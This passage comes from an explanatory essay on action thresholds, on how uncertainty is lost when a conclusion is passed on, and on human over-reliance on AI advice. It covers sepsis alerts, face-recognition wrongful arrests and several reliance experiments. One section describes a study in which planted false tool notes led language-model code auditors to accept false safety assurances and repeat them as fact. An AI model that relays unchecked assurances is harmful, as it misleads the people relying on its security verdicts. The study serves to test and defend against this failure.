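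*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019) objects that in most applications nobody can measure the gain and the loss. Wynants and colleagues reply that a precise figure is often unnecessary. Analysts can ask for the highest and lowest number of false positives that people would reasonably accept for one true positive, and calculate net benefit across that range. If the model beats both simple policies across the whole range, the exact ratio doesn't matter. If it beats them in only part of the range, the decision depends on a disagreement about values that more data on the model will not settle.

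### Epic's sepsis alert before and after 2021

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021), the best-known test of the model, reviewed 38,455 past stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. At the alert threshold, a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its recall was therefore 33% and its precision 12%, less than twice the base rate. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the cases it caught, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

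These figures imply that the alert had a net benefit of about 14 true cases per 1,000 stays at the exchange rate for a bedside check. Checking every patient once would have had a net benefit of about 20, because the base rate of 7% was already above the 5% threshold. The comparison is crude, since a single check can't catch sepsis that develops days later, but it shows how little the alert helped staff choose whom to check.

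The model also ranked patients poorly. A patient with sepsis scored higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had advertised 76% to 83% on this measure, called the area under the curve (AUC), according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

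Another weakness was that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the alert partly reflected a judgement they had already made. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Kamran and others in which the AUC fell from 62% to 47% when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The model therefore did no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

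The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses decision trees instead of a regression formula and is trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 7% to 14% for the old one and 13% to 26% for the new one. The new version's AUC fell only slightly when they excluded scores from after clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

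Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently over 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. At a cutoff that balanced missed cases against false alarms, it flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, with a precision of 11.4%. Their timing results were less reassuring than Wong's, because the AUC held up before the first antibiotic order but fell from 89% to 75% before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Precision never exceeded 50%, however high they set the cutoff, and the model had a positive net benefit only at low action thresholds. A high score can therefore justify a check, but it cannot by itself justify any treatment that should be given only when sepsis is more likely than not.

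Tuttle and colleagues' Boston results fit this pattern. Their figures imply a net benefit of about 14 true cases per 1,000 stays if staff check only the flagged patients, compared with −16 if they check every patient. If staff gave flagged patients the drastic treatment, the net benefit would be about −40.

Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch have generally had higher reported AUCs than Epic's model, although Dutta and colleagues caution that differences between patient populations make such comparisons difficult. There is little evidence that Epic's alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study, in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. They suspect that staff who had become more aware of sepsis also recorded milder cases, which would lower the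 death rate even if the alert helped nobody.

### Who pays for a false flag

The people who choose a threshold are often not the ones harmed by a false flag. Suppose a tax office uses a system with a precision of 14%. The office counts only its own time, so it loses 1 unit when it audits an honest taxpayer and gains 20 when it catches a fraud. Its threshold is therefore 5%, and it audits everyone the system flags. But an honest taxpayer may have to pay an accountant and spend months worrying about the result. If that harm counts for another 9 units, C is 10 and the threshold rises to 33%. The system's precision is below that, so the office should not audit on the flag alone.

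The formula works just as well with everyone's losses in it, which answers the mathematical objection. Wynants and colleagues point out that doctors and patients value outcomes differently and that the patients' values matter more. They also want analyses made for society as a whole to include losses such as time off work. But the tax office can still use the formula without counting the taxpayer's 9 units.

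The objection is weaker in medicine than elsewhere. A flagged patient might have sepsis, so the person who risks the loss may also receive the gain, and a doctor can often ask the patient which matters more to them. An honest taxpayer cannot benefit in this way from an audit, because the money recovered from frauds goes to the treasury. An innocent person whom the police stop cannot benefit in this way either. A low threshold is therefore harder to justify for audits and police stops, even when C and B are the same as in a hospital.

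Officials may also consider a check minor because it takes them only a few minutes, but a street stop can frighten or humiliate someone, or make them late for work. One remedy is to start with the check that burdens the flagged person least. A clerk could compare a tax return with the employer's records before anyone writes to the taxpayer, and the office could open an audit only if the comparison made it likely enough that the flag was right. The comparison has to use records that the system had not already used, or it will add no new evidence.

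Small burdens also add up. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, but 24 when they counted hour by hour. If the nurse checks each flagged patient once, the false alerts create 6 units of burden for a benefit of 20. If the nurse repeats the check at every alert, the burden rises to 24 for the same benefit, and the checks are no longer worthwhile. C can also rise with the number of checks, because other patients wait while the nurse examines one. This calculation leaves out the further harm when staff start to ignore the alerts.

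Hospitals can mute an alert for some hours after it fires. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUC from 62% to 53%, little better than chance, probably because an early false alert muted later ones as the patient was developing sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest that an alert could instead put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. They found that 21 to 35 alerts were needed to find one case of sepsis within the next twelve hours, but only four to eight to find one at any time before the patient left hospital.

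## How uncertainty is lost before the decision

A nurse or a police officer can apply an action threshold only if they know roughly how likely a flag is to be right. The system that raised the flag may have that information, but software and people drop parts of it before the flag reaches the nurse or officer.

Some information about uncertainty is lost when a cut-off turns scores into flags. Suppose that 100 of the 575 flagged patients in the earlier example have very high scores, and 45 of them have sepsis. The other 475 only just passed the cut-off, and 35 of them have sepsis. The chance of sepsis is then 45% in the first group and about 7% in the second. By the thresholds in the previous section, the high scorers should get the drastic treatment, which requires a 33% chance of sepsis, and the rest should get only a bedside check, which requires 5%. If the alert is the same for everyone,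 the doctor can only assume a 14% chance for each patient, so nobody gets the drastic treatment.

More uncertainty is lost when one person reports to another. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Somebody draws a conclusion from evidence, then passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The receiver can't judge whether the conclusion follows, so they have to decide whether to trust the sender. No large organisation could work without this, because nobody has time to reread every file. But the receiver never learns of the doubts that the sender had, or should have had.

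Two messages from a bank investigator about Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, show how quickly uncertainty can be lost. Yu and Wessler, who work on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), described her case in spring 2026. A thief had impersonated customers at Maryland banks, and the investigator sent a security-camera picture to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through face-recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator then wrote to police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

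Those officers could not tell from the word "recognized" that the identification came from software. The first county's suspicion also looked like separate evidence for the identification, although both came from the same search. The detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought the two women looked alike. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

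### What a 93% match measures

The best-documented case of this kind is Robert Dillon's. Police arrested Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant more than 300 miles away. A face search had produced what an officer called a "93% match". Dillon is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for him in July, traces the search result from the restaurant's camera to the arrest warrant.

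A face-recognition system converts a photograph into a string of numbers called a template. It compares that template with those of all the photographs in a database and gives each pair a similarity score, which measures how close the two templates are. Designers choose the scale, and some systems show a percentage while others show a number up to 1,000. One system's 93% might therefore be another's 930, and few people would mistake 930 for a probability. WIRED's *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools* explains that the scores represent how similar two images are according to the algorithm.

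As with the ranking scores described earlier, a high similarity score does not necessarily mean a high probability of a correct match. The score depends only on the two photographs, but the probability that they show the same person also depends on how many other people the system searched and whether the culprit was among them. WIRED identifies the system in Dillon's case as FACES, which the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for police across the state. In 2022, it held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs.

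Some invented figures show how much the size of the database matters. Suppose that each of the 38.5 million images shows a different person, that the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and that his photograph then always scores at least 93. The chance that a candidate with such a score is the culprit depends on how often the photographs of other people score as high:

| How often a wrong photograph scores 93 or more | Wrong candidates per search | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
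|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | about 39 | about 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 4 | about 11% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 0.4 | about 56% |

The same score can therefore mean a 1% chance or a 56% chance. This is the base-rate problem from the sepsis example, but as if there were millions of healthy patients for each sick one. A blurred or shadowed photograph makes it harder for the system to tell people apart, which moves a search towards the top row. Nobody can turn a score of 93% into a probability without knowing the rate in the left-hand column for photographs of that quality.

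If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. The system still returns the most similar faces, and with tens of millions in the database, the closest one may look a lot like the culprit. Even if the culprit is in the database, at most one person on the list can be right, so a list of fifty people has a precision of at most 2%. The right person may also be far from the top.

Journalists can mistake a similarity score for confidence in a match as easily as police can. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) sharply criticises the investigation but also reports that the software concluded "with 93 percent confidence" that the suspect was Dillon. The industry adds to the confusion by also calling similarity scores confidence scores.

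### From a photograph of a screen to a warrant

Most of the account that follows is allegation. Dillon's lawyers quote police notes and the warrant, but they plead many details "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims they think are true but have not yet proved.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. An officer watched the security footage the next morning and put two photographs in his report. The lawyers allege the officer photographed the computer screen with his phone instead of copying the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, and photographing a screen adds glare and loses detail.

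The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer. The investigator searched booking photographs and the local register of sex offenders, found nobody, and sent the pictures to neighbouring forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. He emailed the result on 15 December, and the investigator recorded it in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

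If the allegations are right, that message left out almost everything the investigator needed to judge the match, including the number of candidates, their scores and a warning about the quality of the pictures. Seeing a runner-up at 92% would have shown the investigator that the system could barely distinguish Dillon from someone else. The sergeant also allegedly did not say that the result was only a lead, and the lawyers see no sign that the investigator asked for the missing information.

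The lawyers describe an earlier case at the same sheriff's office in which an analyst allegedly removed an even plainer warning. In 2015, detectives investigating a fifty-dollar drug sale ran a poor photograph through FACES. The system returned Willie Allen Lynch as a low-confidence match, but the analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information before his trial to challenge it.

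On the day the email arrived, the investigator called Dillon, who remembers him saying, "I'm convinced it was you." Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, left by skin cancer. According to the lawyers, the investigator kept no record of the call and never compared the scar with the footage.

Police could have looked for evidence that didn't depend on Dillon's face. The suspect collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app that required a payment method, a telephone number or an email address. The restaurant might also have had clearer footage of a regular customer's earlier visits. The lawyers allege that police asked for neither the order details nor the earlier footage. Nobody showed the girl any photographs, but the investigator had a colleague show the manager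 a photo array of six pictures, including Dillon's. The manager chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

The investigator had also asked for records from number-plate cameras. Two days after the manager made her choice, an analyst reported that no camera in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The case then sat untouched for six months.

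In July 2024, the investigator applied for a warrant, repeating the sentence about the 93% match and adding that the manager had picked out the same man the sergeant had identified by face recognition. According to the lawyers, he left out the number-plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to Fort Myers, the poor quality of the pictures and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later, after his lawyer produced evidence that Dillon had been at work on the day of the incident.

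The number 93 was passed on at every step, but the application that reached the judge no longer included the shadowed picture, the list of other faces or the evidence in Dillon's favour. Each person in the chain could also assume that somebody else would do the checking. The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that the State Attorney's Office decides on warrants. The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, has said that he would probably throw out an officer who brought him a face-recognition hit as grounds for an arrest.

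The lawsuit is at an early stage. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* reports that the sheriff's office said it could not comment on pending litigation. The ACLU of Florida's case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), lists the suit only as filed, and public coverage mentions no answer from the defendants or ruling.

### Why the line-up was not a second witness

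The manager's choice probably supports the match less than it seems to, even though she had seen the suspect several times and was certain. The software had already picked Dillon out of millions of people because he resembled the man in the footage. Police normally choose the other photographs in an array, called fillers, to resemble the person they suspect, so these fillers would have looked like Dillon and only indirectly like the man the manager remembered. A witness who picks the face closest to her memory from the six will probably pick the one the software chose, because both are looking for a resemblance to the same man.

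The effect on the probability can be large. In the middle row of the table, a candidate has an 11% chance of being the culprit. This example assumes that a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the array. If a mistaken tip had led police to an innocent man, a witness who could only guess would pick him one time in six. A guilty man would then be almost five times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so being picked would raise the 11% to about 38%. If software had chosen the innocent man because he resembled the culprit, the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and her choice would raise the 11% only to about 15%.

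On these assumptions, the number-plate search deserved more weight than the line-up. Cameras don't cover every road, and a visitor can arrive in someone else's car, so an empty search can't clear anyone by itself. But if the cameras would have recorded a guilty man's vehicles half the time, the empty result halves the odds and lowers the probability from 15% to about 8%, which is less than it was before the line-up. A camera search also doesn't depend on what Dillon looks like, so its result, unlike the manager's choice, is independent of the software's mistake.

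Having an officer compare the photographs, as the Maryland detectives did, has the same weakness, because the officer is also looking at someone the software chose for the resemblance. Even professional facial examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated searches, according to the ACLU's lawyers.

### How many arrests are known

Yu and Wessler named 14 people, including Williams and Dillon, whom American police had wrongly arrested after false face-recognition results. By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15, and in more than half of those cases a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo array. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project has since counted at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

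The true number is probably higher. A case becomes public only if the accused person finds out that police used the software, and this can take years. Police arrested Williams in 2021, but her case was not public until April 2026. Wessler, one of Dillon's lawyers, says some officers deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. The list is evidence of how the mistakes happen, but it can't show what share of matches are wrong, because nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person.

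Another case, not on the ACLU's list, has already produced a ruling. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That principle would not settle Dillon's case, because the Jacksonville Beach police can argue that the manager corroborated the match. The outcome may depend largely on whether the court accepts a line-up built around a match as corroboration of that match.

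Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes a complaint by Angela Lipps, who spent more than five months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota although no witness had picked her out. The thief had used a fake identity card, and police ran the card's photograph through face-recognition software, which returned Lipps as a match. Police in West Fargo saw the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Lipps alleges that police in neighbouring Fargo presented the same match as a positive identification.

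Fargo's officers also believed that the software had analysed the banks' security footage, but it had searched only the photograph on the card, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). The police chief at the time later pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card is not necessarily the one who used it. Even a correct match would therefore not have established who committed the thefts.

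### When the reader is a language model

Software increasingly replaces the officer who receives a colleague's conclusion. Programmers use static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it and report possible flaws. Some companies now give those reports to a language model that judges whether the code is safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether such models detect errors in the reports.

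Liu and Gao took pairs of functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) written in C or C++. One function in each pair had a known security flaw and the other was the repaired version. A typical flaw is a missing check, such as when a program looks up an item in a list by its number without first making sure the list is that long. An attacker can exploit this to reach other parts of the computer's memory. They built their own analysis tool so they knew which of its notes were true, and asked each model to judge the same function with different notes.

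Some of the notes were false assurances that the missing check was there. One cited a line as checking a number, when that line only ended the function. Others were false alarms that the repaired function still lacked its check. A model could refute most of these notes by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each model's verdicts when given false notes with its verdicts when given true notes about the same operations. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs, using eleven model configurations from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

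True notes barely helped. Showing a model everything the tool had correctly found raised its accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. False notes had opposite effects depending on what they claimed, as the results for one model, deepseek-chat, show:

| Correct verdicts by deepseek-chat | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions (false notes were assurances) | 75% | 64% |
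| Repaired functions (false notes were alarms) | 67% | 79% |

False assurances led the model to miss real flaws, but false alarms made it more accurate. When the model was wrongly told that a check was missing, it went to the line in question, found the check and cleared the function. It more often accepted a false claim that a check was present, repeating it as fact and moving on. The model openly disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

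Liu and Gao then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven further models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". False assurances reduced accuracy on flawed functions by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Most exceptions to the pattern were models that called nearly everything vulnerable, so no note could change their verdicts much.

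The models could have caught most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim against the code as a separate task, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Part of the gap may still arise because false assurances are harder to refute. A reader can refute a false alarm by finding one line but has to search the whole function to be sure that a check is absent.

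The wording of the task probably encouraged trust. The standard instructions told the models that the analysis was "exact for this function's code", which hid the tool's uncertainty before they read any notes. But the same sentence covered the alarms, and the models still disputed those. Readers seem more likely to keep checking when a claim gives them a reason to. A face match accuses somebody, as an alarm does, but it also gave an investigator who had run out of leads the answer he was looking for. That may be why it ended his search, as an assurance would.

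When Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code beside each note, the models did no better at resisting false assurances, even though the line showed that the note was wrong. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain was only 7 points and could have been due to chance.

Checking the claims in a separate request worked better. The model first had to compare every claim with the code, then give its verdict in response to a second request that listed the claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The check used the same model, but it compared the claims with the code, which the tool's mistakes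 had not altered, whereas the Jacksonville Beach line-up began with the software's own choice.

These results come from short functions and deliberately planted errors. A real tool's mistakes may be harder to refute than a note citing the wrong line, so models might follow them more often. The size of the effect is also uncertain. On the 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat scored only 6 points lower with false assurances, a difference that could be chance. When Liu and Gao pooled all their data on that model, the drop was 8 points and statistically significant.

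## What people do with bad advice

The language models that Liu and Gao tested often repeated false assurances that they could have refuted. In many experiments, people make the same mistake and do worse with a bad adviser than they would have done alone. In hospitals and control rooms, the more common complaint is that staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. There is good evidence for both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a rule meant to reduce one can make the other worse.

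### Film questions that a chatbot got wrong

A chatbot will answer almost any question, which may discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult a chatbot. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained on text would probably invent an answer. The chatbot's model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

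In the first two experiments, participants without the chatbot declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. Those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
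|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pair of conditions, no stakes (812 people in all) | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder of stakes at every question (843 people): no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people): no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

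It is reasonable to answer instead of declining if you believe the chatbot is probably right and, as for participants without stakes, there is no penalty for a wrong guess. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of over-reliance. Participants without stakes got 27.5% of the questions right on their own but only 9.2% with the chatbot, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident with the chatbot, averaging 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30 without it.

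Having money at stake made people more careful. They consulted the chatbot a little less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in the experiment with reminders) and got more answers right when they had it. But the rates in that experiment imply that the average participant with the chatbot still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average participant without it. Participants could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

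Stakes changed the share of declined answers by similar amounts in the groups with and without access to AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect.

The researchers picked questions that the chatbot would get wrong, so the experiments can't show how often chatbots mislead people. Newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly, although all three that the researchers tried got one of them wrong. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, which would do much less harm. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked anything up. People who already had an answer on the screen may have been less likely to search for one, which would explain part of the gap.

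### Puzzles with a planted mistake

The three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used a chatbot that was right about half the time, because an adviser that is always wrong can't show whether people tell good advice from bad. The 1,372 participants were given puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

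In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 80% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one most people think of first, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those counted as following the chatbot would have given the same answer without it. The fall from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure because it compares randomly assigned groups and includes people who never opened the chat. Average confidence rose from 65% to 77%, even though half the advice was wrong.

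In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

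Financial incentives and feedback also helped people when they had no advice. In the control group, participants solved 42% of puzzles alone and 31% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of 12 percentage points. With incentives and feedback, they solved 64% alone and 46% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of 19 points. These figures are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they don't suggest that incentives and feedback reduced the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. Shaw and Nave tested incentives and feedback only together, so the experiment can't show which made people more selective.

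### A robot that disagreed at random

In both of those experiments, participants could in principle work out or remember the right answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which people had only a fleeting impression to go on. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight grey pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then answer again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

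In the experiment, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online each played twelve rounds. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were right, but only 54% of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Online, the figure fell from 65% to 41%. A random adviser choosing between two options is right half the time overall, but when it disagrees with a person, it is right only if the person was wrong, which was the case in about 28% of disagreements in the laboratory and 35% online.

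Even among participants who kept their answers, confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed and fell by 8 to 9 points when it disagreed. Participants who changed their answers had initially been less confident than those who did not (49 out of 100 in the laboratory, compared with 66). The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

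It was reasonable for participants to defer to the robot when unsure, because they rated it better at the task than themselves. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but the game never told them who had been right. Their one clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time would agree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about eight of twelve rounds, but this robot agreed in about six. That difference is too small to notice in a single game, although an operator who worked with the same system for months could detect it without ever learning the correct answers.

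The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the game does not resemble real military targeting. By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, found that participants often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong, and that none mentioned following its advice blindly. This evidence comes from written comments, which may not match what people do. The question was also a moral one, and people may defer more readily to a machine about what a picture showed than about whether an act is right.

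### Telling people how good the adviser is

If people defer because they overrate the adviser, telling them its actual record should help. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants each claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. The 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed which contestant was truthful. They then saw an AI system's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch.

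The guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers created advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time by selecting transcripts according to whether GPT-4 had guessed right. They told half of the participants how accurate the adviser was.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
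| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who did not know an AI adviser's record switched to its recommendations almost as often when it was terrible as when it was good. They expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Telling people the record made them switch less often to the recommendations of the two weaker advisers, but made little difference for the best one, which was as accurate as they expected.

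The evidence is less clear on accuracy than on switching. With the 20% adviser, both groups finished at about the same accuracy, 26% without disclosure and 25% with it. The uninformed group lost 5 points because it had started higher, at about 31%. Disclosure also did not end over-reliance. People who knew that the adviser was right only one time in five still switched to its guess on 14% of the transcripts, even though picking one of the three contestants at random would have been right a third of the time.

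Participants in the same experiment overrated the weak adviser but relied too little on the one that was right 60% of the time. On the transcripts that came with this better adviser, their own guesses were right about 37% of the time. Always taking the AI's guess would have raised that to 60%, but they finished at 46% to 48%, even when they knew its accuracy. They thought their own guesses were about 60% likely to be right, so they saw no reason to prefer the AI's.

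Disclosure may also work partly by making people think about accuracy at all. Before showing the AI's guesses to smaller additional groups, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how often they expected the AI to be right. That question alone changed how often people switched to the weakest adviser.

### Experts with an imperfect assistant

Most people in these experiments were amateurs at the task, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with a prediction from an AI system. The predictions were the real output of a working system trained on one set of breast-cancer images. They were very accurate for about half of the images in the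 study and substantially wrong for the rest.

The assistance reduced the pathologists' typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had a ten-second countdown. But a laboratory needs about 25% tumour cells for one common kind of DNA test, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%. By that measure, wrong advice led the pathologists to abandon 38 correct judgements, while right advice led them to correct only 29 mistaken ones. Estimates could become more accurate on average and still produce more wrong decisions, because a shift in an estimate changes the decision only if it crosses the cut-off.

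The 38 overturned judgements are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, which is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review by Goddard and others found in other branches of medicine. The chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct judgement must be higher than 7%, because the 560 also include estimates for which the advice was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start.

Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells made by eye are known to vary widely, and a pathologist who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later. The study had no second group working twice without AI, which would have shown how often this happens. Practice on the same images might also explain part of the average improvement.

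The pathologists rarely adopted the AI's number outright. A statistical model of their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI prediction of 40% would therefore end up near 30%, which looks like a cautious compromise but crosses the cut-off. The weight on the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. There were 19 overturned judgements in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 points to 28 with the countdown. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

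Experts can also follow a system when it flags nothing. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on reading mammograms, reports that readers did worse on cases where the AI had missed something. False prompts changed how they searched the image, and they looked at each point for slightly less time than when they read without AI. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, covered several medical specialties and found that wrong output from decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

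### Alarms that people ignore

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and they can usually dismiss a warning with a click and a reason. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

Doctors can override most alerts without under-relying on them. If six out of seven alerts are false, a doctor who judged every one perfectly would override 86% of them. Identifying under-reliance therefore requires checking which alerts doctors override. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of these overrides and considered about half of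 them appropriate. The rest suggest under-reliance, though judging an alert is easier for a reviewer with time to study the record than for a doctor with a patient in the room.

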